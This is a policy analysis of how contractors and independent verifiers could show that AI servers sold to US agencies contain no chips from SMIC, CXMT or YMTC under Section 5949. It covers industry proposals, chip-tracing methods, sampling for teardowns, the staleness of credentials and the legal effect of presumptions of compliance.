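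For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO bought 16 supposedly military-grade parts through internet trading platforms and sent parts to an independent laboratory for testing. None of the 16 was legitimate. GAO had made up four of the part numbers, and four vendors supplied parts for them anyway. When GAO asked for parts dated after the real manufacturer's last production run, it found that vendors altered the markings to match. GAO was buying from a risky part of the market, so the result doesn't show how common fakes are in ordinary purchasing. But it suggests that such vendors would also provide whatever provenance certificate the customer wanted.

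These figures are old, and contractors have since had to improve their controls. All seven contractors interviewed for GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* had systems for detecting fakes, but DOD had not decided how to assess those systems. The problem persists, however. In May 2024, a court sentenced a Florida man to 78 months in prison for trafficking in fake Cisco network equipment, the Justice Department (2024) announced.

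Counterfeiters have to disguise these fakes, but a typical SMIC-made regulator banned by Section 5949 is a genuine product that a Western chip company sells under its own name. Until now, hardly anybody has had a reason to hide where it came from. That will change in December 2027. SIA told the FAR Council that changing a non-compliant chip can cost a semiconductor company $100,000 to $10 million. That creates a strong temptation to leave the chip alone and sign the form, though nobody knows how many companies will do so.

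### The chip industry's defence of certificates

In its 2024 comments, SIA argued that certificates already work. It said contractors sign them on matters such as child labour, human trafficking and domestic sourcing, and the government can rely on them because the penalties for misrepresentation are severe. SIA gave no figures on how often the certificates are true. One of its examples was self-certification under the Section 889 ban, which GSA's auditors had called inadequate a year earlier.

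Penalties give firms a reason not to lie and to question their suppliers, but they can't give a firm information that its suppliers refuse to share. The threat works best on sellers like Aventura, if they expect to get caught, and worst on the 44 per cent in BIS's survey.

SIA had a stronger argument when it said that collecting provenance data would add little assurance. If the server firm sends the government a list of foundries, it has to get the list from the same suppliers whose certificates it would otherwise have relied on, and a supplier that would sign a false certificate could also provide a false list. A list that names a factory does give investigators something specific to check, but SIA is right that requiring more paperwork doesn't make the information more accurate. The argument loses its force once somebody independent compares the list with the foundry's invoices.

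Provenance records can also contain trade secrets. SIA warned that a government database of everyone's suppliers would attract thieves. Companies that didn't want to share the information might stop selling to the government, which is a small customer for most of them. These objections apply to giving the records to customers or agencies, but they don't apply to showing them to an independent party under a duty of confidence, which SIA itself proposed.

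### What SIA proposed instead

SIA offered several alternatives to a compulsory provenance requirement, and they differ a good deal in how much checking they involve.

SIA proposed using independent assessors, modeled on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The government would write the criteria, and any company could choose to hire an assessor to evaluate and certify its "supply chain processes". A chip supplier could then keep its secrets from its customers. But because the assessment would cover processes, a company with excellent purchasing procedures could pass and still ship a server containing a regulator chip made by SMIC. SIA also didn't specify any legal protection for a company that passed.

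The government would host a web portal with one standard form, open to American and foreign suppliers. Filling it in would be optional, but once a supplier had done so, its customers couldn't ask it to complete another. Suppliers would renew the form regularly, perhaps every year. SIA wanted the government to accept the form as satisfying the reasonable inquiry standard. This would save suppliers from answering dozens of slightly different questionnaires, but nobody would check the answers. The list that Commerce is now considering seems related to this idea.

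Under a product standards approach, industry and government would agree on standards for chips, and companies would certify their own products against them. SIA suggested trust, operational security and environmental sustainability as possible criteria. It also wanted the United States to coordinate with the European Union, whose Chips Act calls for similar standards. The sustainability criterion, however, has no bearing on whether SMIC made a chip.

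Under DOD's existing counterfeit-parts rule, a contractor must trace a part only as far as the original manufacturer or a source that manufacturer has authorised. SIA rightly called this more manageable than full provenance. It makes sense for counterfeits, because an authorised distributor is unlikely to sell fakes. For Section 5949 it would miss the main problem, because a contractor could stop at the authorised distributor of a respectable Western brand and never learn which foundry made the chip.

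SIA wrote this in 2024, when the FAR Council was still considering whether to make provenance details compulsory, and hiring an assessor must have looked attractive by comparison. Chip companies now have much less reason to want assessors, and one paragraph is not enough evidence that SIA is a committed supporter.

### What The Box Commons proposed

In its 1 April 2026 comment on the proposed rule, The Box Commons asked the FAR Council to recognise independent credentials as an optional way to comply. A contractor whose AI system had passed an outside check of where its chips came from would earn a rebuttable presumption that it had made a reasonable inquiry. The comment cited FedRAMP and CMMC, DOD's certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, as models.

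The agency would presume only that the firm had checked properly for covered chips. The firm would still have to certify separately that the server contained none. The comment also mentions "enhanced safe harbor protections" but describes none beyond the presumption. It doesn't specify how long a credential would last, what evidence would overturn the presumption, or who would decide whether a verifier was competent.

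The Box Commons made three other requests:

- It wanted guidance on what a reasonable inquiry means for AI chips in particular, covering several tiers of suppliers and not just the first.
- It wanted the Council to write these rules together with the planned ones on supply chain risks from chips that are *not* banned, so that one credential could serve both purposes.
- It asked whether AI systems used for threat detection or operational planning count as critical systems, to which the wider prohibition applies.

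The comment usefully notes that operators replace and upgrade AI hardware quickly, so a server that complied when the agency signed the contract may contain different chips a year later. But a credential issued on a particular date can also become outdated, and the comment doesn't explain how verifiers would keep up with hardware changes.

The organisation also has an interest in the outcome. It says it is developing standards "for exactly this purpose", so a rule that rewarded credentials would create demand for its work. This is a reason to want evidence that The Box Commons can trace chips, which its comment doesn't provide. The interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and SIA's members have at least as much at stake on the other side. The organisation says its standards will follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that is a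 general guide to managing the risks of AI systems and doesn't provide a method for tracing who fabricated a component such as a power regulator.

### What other commenters wanted

Other trade associations described the same lack of knowledge that BIS did, but mostly asked for a lighter duty. The National Defense Industrial Association, or NDIA (2024), which represents more than 1,700 companies, said commercial customers don't ask for provenance, so the industry generally doesn't track it. Some manufacturers buy identical components from several vendors and store them together, so they can't tell which vendor's component went into which product. NDIA also warned that commercial software for mapping supply chains relies on outdated and inaccurate information, which is a problem for contractors who hoped to use it for their reasonable inquiry.

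NDIA proposed that contractors who reasonably rely on their suppliers' certificates should not have to pay to replace covered chips. It also supported a government list of products that contain these chips. SIA doubted that the government could keep such a list accurate.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), an association of firms that sell commercial goods and services to the government, supported the list too. In its draft comments, members asked for the narrower inquiry used under Section 889, which covers only information the firm already has. Members also pointed to the federal certificate on child labour, in which a seller states that it has made a good-faith effort to check for violations and isn't aware of any.

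A certificate like that would easily solve the honest seller's problem, because the server firm could sign it truthfully even if an SMIC chip turned up later. But the agency would learn nothing more about the server. The certificate might also need a change in the law, because Section 5949 requires contractors to certify that the chips are absent, not that they did their best to exclude them.

The Professional Services Council, whose members sell services to the government, commented on the 2026 draft. In its summary, PSC (2026) asked for a better-defined reasonable inquiry, a more workable reporting deadline and clearer waivers, but didn't mention outside verifiers. There seems to be little demand for them apart from The Box Commons and SIA's old suggestion.

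| Proposal | What the check covers | Who checks | What the firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA: independent assessors | A company's supply chain processes | An assessor that the company hires | Certification of compliance, while secrets stay hidden from customers |
| SIA: web portal | A supplier's answers on a standard form | Nobody outside the supplier | The form satisfies the reasonable inquiry standard, and customers can't demand another |
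| SIA: product standards | Chips, against agreed criteria | The company itself | A common way to show compliance |
| SIA: counterfeit-parts rule | The path back to the original manufacturer or its authorised source | The contractor | No duty to trace any further |
| The Box Commons: credentials | Provenance of the chips in an AI system | An independent credentialing body | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable inquiry |
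| NDIA: reliance on certificates | Suppliers' certificates | The contractor | No duty to pay for replacing covered chips |
| The Coalition for Government Procurement: good-faith certificate | The seller's own effort and knowledge | The seller | A promise it can truthfully make |

The portal would cost firms almost nothing, and its benefit would be more certain than that of The Box Commons' credential because the government would have to accept the form. If both existed, it's hard to see why a firm would pay for the credential just to satisfy the inquiry requirement.

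### Are the banned chips in the AI accelerators?

The Box Commons says it limits its proposal to AI hardware because SMIC, CXMT and YMTC take part in the AI supply chain at various tiers, sometimes as "sub-tier foundry providers". It adds that several leading accelerator makers have fabrication relationships with organisations in countries of concern. It gives no source for either claim.

The claim looks doubtful for the accelerators themselves. CXMT and YMTC make memory chips and don't fabricate processors for other companies. SMIC, the third company, fabricates accelerators for Huawei, but a US agency is unlikely to order those. TSMC fabricates the best-known American designs, and SIA says that companies in allied places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe manufacture nearly 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips. As for "relationships" in China, a packaging contract with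 a firm that isn't on the list wouldn't by itself make an accelerator a covered chip.

The cheap parts around the accelerators are another matter. American chip suppliers use Chinese foundries disproportionately for three kinds of chip, BIS found, and an AI server can contain all of them:

- **Analogue chips**, such as the power regulators that feed the accelerators.
- **Discrete chips**, such as single transistors and diodes, which do one simple job on a circuit board.
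- **Optoelectronic chips**, which convert between electricity and light, for instance in fibre-optic network connections.

Price is the main reason to use a Chinese foundry. Where suppliers could compare prices, 72 per cent of wafers were cheaper at the Chinese foundry, and the median price there was 10 per cent lower. That difference matters to a company that sells regulator chips for a few cents each.

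Memory and storage are also worth checking, because YMTC makes the flash memory used in storage drives and CXMT makes working memory. BIS's survey covered foundries, so it has no estimate of how often either company's chips end up in servers. It also didn't separate AI servers from other technology hardware, so the ranking of suspect chips here is an inference from chip types, not a count of chips in actual servers.

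If the inference is right, The Box Commons' two main requests conflict. Its credential would sensibly cover the chips in an entire AI system, but its proposed guidance would concentrate on accelerators and other AI processors. A verifier who followed that guidance would spend the client's money checking the chips least likely to break the rule.

There is little reason to limit the scheme to AI, since the regulator that causes trouble in an AI server may also be in a network switch or a hospital scanner. Starting with AI servers makes more sense, because they are expensive and a verifier's fee would add relatively little to the price. Once a verifier has traced a particular regulator, the result is useful for every other product that contains it, at least until the designer moves production to a different foundry.

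## What can a verifier find out about where a chip was made?

A verifier who wants to know which foundry made a power regulator can start by asking the company that designed it, which nearly always knows. It is harder to check that the answer is true and that it applies to the particular regulator in the server. The methods for checking range from reading invoices to cutting chips open, and the more thorough ones generally cost more. No single method can prove that a whole server is free of banned chips.

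### Certificates and purchase records

A supplier's certificate is easy to produce and proves only that someone signed it. Purchase records are harder to fake because they have to agree with one another. A verifier can compare a chip designer's wafer orders, invoices and delivery notes with its chip sales. Suppose the designer sold a million regulators last year, but its invoices from an approved foundry cover only enough wafers for 700,000. The other 300,000 may have come from stock, or the designer may have another foundry that it hasn't disclosed.

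This comparison probably takes a few days of skilled work for each designer. A designer that keeps a second, false set of records could defeat it, and so could a distributor that mixes in chips from elsewhere.

Designers also send customers a notice when they change where a chip is made, and many of these notices are free online. Microchip's *Product Change Notification* (2020) announced that SMIC would become an additional source for some of the American company's small flash memory chips. Silicon Labs, also American, added SMIC as a second foundry for a family of wireless chips in August 2024, about 20 months after Congress enacted the ban. It wanted more capacity, according to its *2406121553 Addendum to 2405011529 Additional Source for EFR32xG21 SoCs* (2024).

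A notice like this is good evidence because the company wrote it for engineers and had no reason to hide the foundry's name. But the lack of a notice doesn't show that a chip was made elsewhere, since a designer that used SMIC from the beginning would have had no change to announce. Either company may also have moved production again since then.

### Lot and date codes

Chips and the reels they arrive on carry codes for the batch, or lot, and usually for the date. With the designer's key to the codes, a verifier can often trace a chip to a foundry in minutes. The codes matter because the part number often isn't enough to identify the foundry. Texas Instruments, for example, can source more than 85 per cent of its "manufacturing flows and technologies" at more than one site, according to its *Manufacturing terminology*.

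Texas Instruments' shipping labels have separate codes for the fabrication site and its country. In *Qualification of new Fab site (CFAB) using qualified Process Technology* (2021), Texas Instruments told customers that some comparators (chips that compare two voltages) could come from Sherman, Texas, or from Chengdu in China. The part numbers stayed the same, but the label would show "SHE" and "USA" for Sherman and "CU3" and "CHN" for Chengdu. On some other chips, the company prints two characters on the chip itself that distinguish those made by TSMC, by the Taiwanese foundry UMC and in its own factories.

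Marking practice varies even within one company. The Dutch chip maker NXP marks one of its chips with a single letter to show where it was made, "Z" for one foundry and "N" for TSMC's Shanghai factory, according to *APCN NX5P3363 FAB EXPANSION SSMC TO TSMC F10* (2020). When NXP added a second factory for some other chips, it told customers in *BGS8x2 Product Release at SSMC as 2nd Source* (2018) that "Product identification does not change".

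NXP also moved a group of small processors from one SMIC factory to another without changing the part numbers. The company could still trace them by a number stored electronically in each chip, according to its *i.MX6SLL/RT1020/RT1050/RT1015/RT1060/RT1064 FAB Site Transfer from SMIC8 to SMICB2* (2019). A verifier would have to power up the chip, read the number and ask NXP what it means. When NXP moved a related processor between the same two factories, it also fixed a design fault and issued new part numbers, according to *i.MX RT1024 Fab Site Transfer from SMIC8 to SMICB2* (2022).

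In the Microchip case, only the company's traceability code separates permitted chips from banned ones. Two of the four chip families already came from Grace Semiconductor, a Shanghai foundry that isn't on the banned list. SMIC's factory is also in Shanghai, so a code that gave only the country or city wouldn't be precise enough.

The date code helps a little. Microchip expected to ship the first SMIC chips with the date code 2024, which means week 24 of 2020. A chip with an earlier code should therefore predate the change, but one with a later code could have come from either foundry.

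Anyone who can relabel a chip can defeat all of this, and the fake military parts that GAO bought show that some vendors will. Codes also get lost when a distributor repacks a reel. For an honest supply chain, though, this is probably the best value of any method. Sometimes a question on a support forum is enough. In *TPS7B81 waferfab origin information required*, Patrick asked one and learned that a voltage regulator came from a factory in Richardson, Texas, and was assembled in Chengdu.

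### Hardware bills of materials

A verifier can use a hardware bill of materials, or parts list, to identify which chips to ask about. Without one, a verifier could check every regulator on the main board and miss the ones inside the power supply. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a standard way to write such lists, with set data fields and example formats, in *A Hardware Bill of Materials Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). It intended the framework for use "on a voluntary and flexible basis".

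The server's builder already has a parts list, because it needs one to build the machine. But the list may allow several interchangeable regulators in the same position, in which case it doesn't show which one was installed. It may also give only a single line to a bought-in unit such as a storage drive, which contains many chips. The list doesn't have to name any foundries either. Producing it takes little effort, and most of the work is filling in the foundry for every chip.

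Hardware lists are much less established than software lists. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026), adoption of software lists sped up because an executive order requires them from companies that sell to US agencies. Allan Friedman, who had led much of the government's work on software lists, was still planning a new effort on hardware lists in November 2025. *Former CISA SBOM official previews new Hardware Bill of Materials effort* (Sara Friedman, 2025) quotes him complaining that the success of software lists had led officials to assume that hardware lists must exist too.

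Like the FAR Council, the Commerce Department has backed away from compulsory lists. It dropped them from its rule on internet-connected cars and accepted a "Declaration of Conformity" instead, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) comments to NIST, the US standards institute.

### Identities inside the chip

A manufacturer can give a chip a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to copy than a printed code. The usual scheme has three steps:

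1. The factory puts a secret key in the chip, or derives one from tiny physical irregularities that no other chip shares.
2. The manufacturer issues a digital certificate for the matching public key and links it to the chip's production record.
3. Later, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with the secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate.

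A correct signature is strong evidence that this is the chip the manufacturer registered, so a relabelled fake would fail the check. It doesn't prove that the production record is true. If the manufacturer registered an SMIC chip as a TSMC one, the signature would still be valid. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also register fakes.

The technical standards have existed for years. IEEE 802.1AR covers device identity, and DICE is a protocol for deriving such an identity from a secret inside the device. But Semiconductor Engineering describes adoption as "spotty, at best". Packaging firms with thin profit margins resisted even SEMI E142, which needs no cryptography and only records where each chip sat on the wafer and where it went in the package. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, which sells systems for keeping these records, said some firms were now losing business because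 they didn't have E142.

Giving a chip a digital identity requires extra circuitry and an extra manufacturing step. That may be trivial for an accelerator, but it's hard to justify for a voltage regulator that sells for a few cents. The best digital evidence will therefore tend to be available for expensive chips, where it is least needed.

### Traceability standards in 2026

In September 2026 NIST finished a general scheme for connecting such records across companies. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes how cryptographic links join records of supply chain events into a timeline. If someone alters an old record, the link to it no longer matches. Each company can keep its own data and disclose only what is necessary, so the scheme doesn't need a central database.

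NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* describes a framework, not a working system for chips, and reports that the accompanying software was still in final review. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that the 2025 draft left out contract manufacturers, distributors, and companies that design chips without making them. A verifier tracing a cheap voltage regulator most needs to follow those companies.

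A separate NIST effort focuses on chips. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, by Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, reports on a January 2026 workshop with chip makers, cloud companies, car makers and government departments. Participants agreed that traceability was too large a problem for any one company, but few wanted to give up their internal systems, and they had no clear view on who should pay. One group gave itself six months to agree on the minimum data a record should contain. The government group thought officials would have to prove they were willing to enforce or reward adoption.

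NIST had not yet started its prototype when it prepared those slides. It planned a workshop on the prototype's progress for spring 2027, and the participants' longer-term goals are for 2028 and 2029. The ban takes effect in December 2027, so the first credentials will have to work without the prototype or the longer-term work.

Industry standards aren't much further along. SEMI (2025) published T26, a specification for tracing electronics with a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single company controls. In the same update, it acknowledged "standards gaps that hinder broader adoption". The first task of SEMI's international traceability project, Phase 0, is to agree on what traceability is for (Grupen-Shemansky, 2026, *SEMI Phase 0 Traceability Project*, presented at the NIST workshop). GlobalPlatform, the industry body that hosts NIST's slides, mainly writes specifications for security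 functions inside chips rather than for recording who fabricated them.

### Visiting the factories

An auditor who visits a foundry can confirm that it exists, that it can make the chip in question and that its production log matches the designer's invoices. But the auditor can't rule out that the designer also uses another foundry. For example, even if TSMC's records were all in order, they wouldn't show whether SMIC had also shipped wafers to the same customer.

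The packaging plant is probably a better place to look. Every foundry that makes the regulator chip has to send its wafers somewhere to be cut and packaged, and the plant's delivery log should show who sent them. If the designer uses two packaging plants, the auditor has to visit both. A plant can also refuse the visit, or alter its records beforehand if it knows the date.

A site audit requires travel and several days of specialist time, so it isn't worth doing for one batch of voltage regulators. It is more reasonable if the same visit covers hundreds of part numbers, or if several verifiers agree to share the results. A large foundry is unlikely to admit an auditor working for one small reseller.

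### Opening the chip

Of the ways to check where a chip was made, a teardown depends least on trusting anyone's claims. A laboratory removes the package, photographs the die (the piece of silicon inside) and compares it with dies whose origin it already knows.

Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop is a well-documented example. Its processor, the Kirin 9006C, is a 5-nanometre design, and industry experts had speculated that SMIC had found a way around US sanctions to make it (Taipei Times, 2024). The speculation was reasonable because a teardown a few months earlier had found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor in a Huawei phone.

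The analysis firm TechInsights opened the laptop and concluded "with high confidence" that TSMC had made the chip. Its report, *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, gives two pieces of evidence. The chip's package dated from week 35 of 2020, more than three years earlier, which suggested old stock. The die was also made with the same process, and had the same stack of metal wiring layers, as the Kirin 9000, a processor TechInsights had already analysed.

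The date alone would have been weak evidence, since people fake dates, but the wiring is much harder to fake. The comparison worked because TechInsights had a related, well-studied chip, and few laboratories have a reference die for every cheap regulator chip. The designer could supply samples from each of its foundries, although a dishonest designer would supply misleading ones.

Moving a design to another production line often leaves traces that a laboratory could find. Texas Instruments had to alter the die of its comparators when it moved them to a different process, even though both factories were its own. Silicon Labs gave its SMIC-made chips a new revision letter and told customers they would need to adapt their software.

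The Semiconductor Industry Association says that physical inspection against a trusted reference takes too much time and money for "broad deployment". It was discussing the search for malicious changes, which may be far subtler than the differences between two foundries' processes. Cost is still a problem for cheap parts such as a voltage regulator, because the laboratory's bill could be thousands of times the part's price, and the inspection destroys it.

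### How many chips would a laboratory have to open?

Since teardowns destroy chips, a verifier can only test a sample. Suppose a share *p* of a large stock of regulators is banned. One chip drawn at random is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one banned chip is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

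To make that chance at least 95 per cent, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The verifier needs 59 samples if 5 per cent of the chips are banned, 299 if 1 per cent are, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. At a hypothetical laboratory fee of $1,000 a chip, testing would cost $59,000, $299,000 and about $3 million respectively.

If 59 sampled chips all pass, the verifier has good evidence that less than 5 per cent of the stock is banned. But if 1 per cent were banned, or 1,000 chips in a stock of 100,000 regulators, the sample would have had only a 45 per cent chance of catching any. The law allows no banned chips, and even a large clean sample can't justify a statement that there are none.

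The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every banned chip it opens. If it recognises nine in ten, and 5 per cent of the chips are banned, the verifier needs 66 samples instead of 59.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the sampled chips are independent of one another. A foundry processes wafers in lots, so if one chip in a lot came from SMIC, all of them did. If a stock is made up of 20 equal lots, one of them from SMIC, a verifier that draws 59 chips at random from the whole stock has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the SMIC lot. If it takes all 59 from one convenient reel that holds a single lot, the chance is 5 per cent, because the other 58 chips add no information to the first.

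Sampling by lot can also save money. If the verifier trusts the lot codes, it can open one chip from each of the 20 lots and find the SMIC lot for certain, with about a third as many samples as random draws would need. If someone has mixed or relabelled the reels, the verifier has to go back to random draws.

Random teardown doesn't work on a single server. If the server contains 2,000 chips and exactly one is from SMIC, a laboratory would have to open 1,900 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling suits a manufacturer's stock of voltage regulators before they are soldered onto boards.

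### Which parts of the AI server to trace

A verifier would start with the builder's parts list and group identical chips. A server might contain 2,000 chips but only 200 different part numbers, and the verifier would usually need to ask which foundries the designer uses only once per part number. It can then focus on where a banned chip is most likely, or where a bad one could do the most harm.

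| Part of the server | Reason to trace it | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Power regulators, transistors and diodes | Cheap parts that designers often order from Chinese foundries | Change notices and reel codes, then the packaging plant's log |
| Memory and storage | CXMT and YMTC make these chips, and other brands may resell them | The maker of the memory chips inside each module or drive |
| Management controller | It can command the whole machine | The designer's foundry invoices |
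| Optical network modules | They arrive as sealed units with chips of their own | The module maker's parts list |
| Accelerators | Low risk of a banned foundry, but a high price that attracts counterfeiters | The chip's cryptographic identity, if it has one |

A verifier would use teardowns as a last resort, such as when the reel code and the invoice indicate different foundries. A few random teardowns might also deter cheating, because a supplier couldn't know which chips the laboratory would open.

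The verifier shouldn't expect to trace every part. If it confirms the origin of 190 of the 200 part numbers but the suppliers of the other ten refuse to answer, the credential should list those ten as unverified. The server firm can then replace those parts, press the suppliers harder or accept the risk.

### Would checking wafer fabrication be enough?

In its *Comments on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association said that if the government must have provenance data, it should ask for the minimum, "for example by limiting the provenance requirement to front-end wafer fabrication". The association also wanted to exclude companies that license ready-made blocks of circuitry to chip designers.

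There is a good case for checking only who fabricated a chip. SMIC is a foundry, so knowing the foundry is enough to answer the most common question about a voltage regulator, which is whether SMIC made it. CXMT and YMTC fabricate memory, so the same check would catch most of their chips. It would also keep out of the file the identities of design contractors and packaging firms, which are among the details that chip companies most want to protect.

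But the ban covers chips that a listed company designed or provided as well as those it produced, so a check of the foundry alone can miss banned chips. For example, a storage controller designed by YMTC, which is on the Section 5949 list, and fabricated by an unlisted company would pass. Huawei isn't on the list at present, but the government could add it or other companies that design chips and own no foundry. If it added Huawei, the same check would miss the Kirin 9006C, which Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, designed and TSMC fabricated.

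Packaging is a weaker objection, because it matters only if the packaging firm is a listed company or one of its affiliates.

A sensible compromise is to investigate the foundry thoroughly and only check the names of the designer, packaging firm and seller against the list. The designer's name is usually on the chip and the seller's is on the invoice, so checking those two takes minutes. Finding the packaging firm's name takes one more question. A government worried about tampering might want more than this, but it would answer most of the questions Section 5949 raises and cost little more than the association's version.

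### When a credential goes stale

A product's credential can become wrong without anyone doing anything improper. Microchip gave customers 53 days between its final notice and the first expected shipment of SMIC chips. NXP allowed about three months for its move between factories, and Texas Instruments allowed six. If a verifier had issued a one-year credential the day before Microchip's notice for a product containing that part, the credential could have been wrong for about ten months.

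The warning may not reach the people who need it. Silicon Labs follows an industry standard in treating a customer's silence for 30 days as acceptance of a change. That customer might be a distributor or a board maker, and the server firm two tiers away might never hear about the change. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested yearly renewal for its standard supplier form, but that would be too slow to catch such a change.

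A verifier could remedy this by tying the credential to lots or date codes instead of the calendar. It would state that it had traced a regulator chip with date codes up to, say, week 30 of 2027. The origin of those chips won't change, so this part of the credential wouldn't go stale. Regulator chips with later codes would need a new check. The verifier could also subscribe to designers' change notices, which several companies send to anyone who registers, and suspend a credential as soon as a relevant notice arrives.

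Two other events should trigger a re-check. When the government adds a company to the list, the verifier can search its files for that name without asking the suppliers anything. When a technician replaces a board in the server, the credential should not cover the machine again until the verifier has seen the new board's record. At a large AI installation, board replacements could require frequent small checks.

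### Reporting a verdict without the secrets

A customer who wants to buy a legal server needs to know only that no listed company made the regulator. A verifier can therefore read the designer's invoices under a confidentiality agreement and give the server firm a short statement listing the part number, the lots covered, the date of the banned list it used, the standard it applied and the result. The statement leaves out the foundry's name, the price and the volumes.

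Someone may later need to prove what the verifier saw. To make this possible, the verifier can compute a hash of the records, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and print it in the credential. If the government disputes the credential two years later, the designer produces the records and an investigator computes the hash again. A match shows that these are the same documents. If the verifier hashed only the foundry's name, a customer could work out which foundry it was, because there are few enough foundries to hash every name and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

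Some information will leak anyway. A competitor who could look up thousands of verdicts might work out which companies buy which parts, and a verdict that changed after an addition to the list would reveal the foundry. The Semiconductor Industry Association has asked for limits on who can query a traceability system, how many times and about which items. It also wants such systems to hold only links to the data, which would stay with its owners.

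The same approach would suit a verifier, whose archive would otherwise be as tempting to thieves as the government database that the association opposed. The verifier could inspect the records at the designer's premises and keep only the hash and its own conclusions. But then it couldn't search the records for a newly banned company without the designer's help, and it would depend on the designer to preserve the evidence. A workable compromise might be to keep an encrypted list of foundry names and leave the invoices, prices and volumes with the designer.

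## How would a presumption of compliance work in law?

A credential is only evidence, and a court or agency can decide how much weight to give it. A presumption settles part of that question in advance. Once one side proves a basic fact, the court or official must accept a second, presumed fact unless the other side offers evidence against it. In the classic example, someone who proves that they mailed a correctly addressed letter doesn't also have to prove that it arrived.

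The firm with the AI server would have to prove the basic fact, which is that it held a valid credential covering the server's power regulators. Its evidence would be the document, the dates and the lot codes. The benefit to the firm would then depend on what the law presumed from that fact and how easily the other side could rebut the presumption.

### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" covers two burdens. The side with the burden of producing evidence loses the point if it offers none. The side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence on both sides is equally strong. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case shifts only the burden of producing evidence.

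Congress chose this version in 1975 over two stronger ones. The committee that drafted the rule wanted presumptions to shift the burden of persuasion as well. The House wanted to treat a presumption as evidence for the jury to weigh with the other evidence. The Senate's Judiciary Committee objected that "Presumptions are not evidence, but ways of dealing with evidence", and the Senate's version became law.

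Suppose the law presumed that a server with a credential contained no covered chips. If the agency produced no evidence of a covered chip, the judge would tell the jury that it could presume there were none, provided it accepted that the credential was valid. If the agency produced a laboratory report identifying an SMIC regulator, the judge could no longer say this. The judge could still tell the jury that it may *infer* from the credential that the chips were permitted, but few juries would find the credential more convincing than the laboratory's photograph of the die.

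Rule 301 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to rebut a presumption. Idaho's evidence rule *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, which has nearly the same wording, requires enough for "reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist". This standard is low because the evidence doesn't have to be convincing.

A presumption of this kind does little for a server firm defending a lawsuit, because the plaintiff normally has to produce evidence and persuade the court anyway. A stronger presumption might require "clear and convincing" evidence in rebuttal, but Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows exceptions only in a federal statute or in the rules themselves, so a procurement regulation could not create such a presumption.

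The presumption is more useful when the firm has to prove something, such as when it asks an official not to exclude it from future contracts. Rule 301 doesn't govern such decisions, so the procurement rules or the contract would have to define the presumption's effect.

### Other ways to protect a firm

Each legal device in the table below could reward the server firm for using a verifier. Their effects differ most if a laboratory later finds a regulator chip made by SMIC in the server.

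| Device | What the firm must prove | What happens when the SMIC chip turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption that the server is clean | It held a valid credential | The presumption fails |
| Conclusive presumption that the server is clean | It held a valid credential | The law still treats the server as compliant |
| Safe harbour | It met the stated conditions | The firm escapes the liabilities that the safe harbour names |
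| Affirmative defence | The facts that make up the defence, such as a careful compliance programme | The firm defeats the claim if it persuades the court |
| Reduced penalty | It did what the law rewards, such as reporting early | The firm is liable but pays less |

A conclusive presumption changes the ban itself. If a credential settled compliance for good, verifiers would in effect decide what agencies could buy, even when everyone knew a particular credential was wrong.

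A safe harbour and an affirmative defence can look very similar in court, because the firm usually has to raise either one and prove that it qualifies. They differ mostly in how they are drafted. A safe harbour specifies in advance what a firm has to do to qualify, while many affirmative defences leave a judge to decide afterwards whether the firm did enough.

### Three things the law could presume

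The law could presume that the firm's inquiry was reasonable, meaning that the firm looked carefully enough for covered chips, even if it missed one.

The law could presume that the firm **did not knowingly make a false statement**. This presumption concerns what the firm's staff knew or chose not to find out. Even with a valid credential, someone would have made a false statement knowingly if they had a private email from the board maker admitting that the regulators came from SMIC.

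It could also presume that the **product contains no covered chip**. This is a claim about the server itself, whatever anyone did or believed.

The Box Commons proposes only the first of these, a presumption of "compliance with the reasonable inquiry standard". A firm with a credential would still be responsible for any banned chip that was found.

The type of credential matters too. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railway was negligent if its train injured someone, partly because there was a rational connection between the injury and negligence. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law on railway accidents, partly because it found no such connection. The committee that drafted Rule 301 thought the Georgia case would probably be decided differently today, but rational connection is still a good test for anyone drafting a presumption.

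A credential for a company's purchasing procedures, like the one the Semiconductor Industry Association once suggested, has a rational connection to whether the company made a reasonable inquiry, but only a weak one to what a particular server contains. A credential that traces specific production lots of regulator chips supports presumptions about both. Neither kind is much evidence of what the company's staff learned from other sources.

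### False claims

The False Claims Act is probably the largest legal risk. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims*, anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government, or causes someone else to present one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation.

Suppose an agency spends $200,000 replacing SMIC regulators in a batch of servers. The firm could owe three times that, $600,000, plus penalties. If a court decided that the servers were worthless to the agency because it had no right to buy them, the court might triple the whole purchase price instead.

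The important word is "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone specifically intended to defraud it, but negligence isn't enough. In *USA. v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed that "innocent mistake[s]" don't create liability either.

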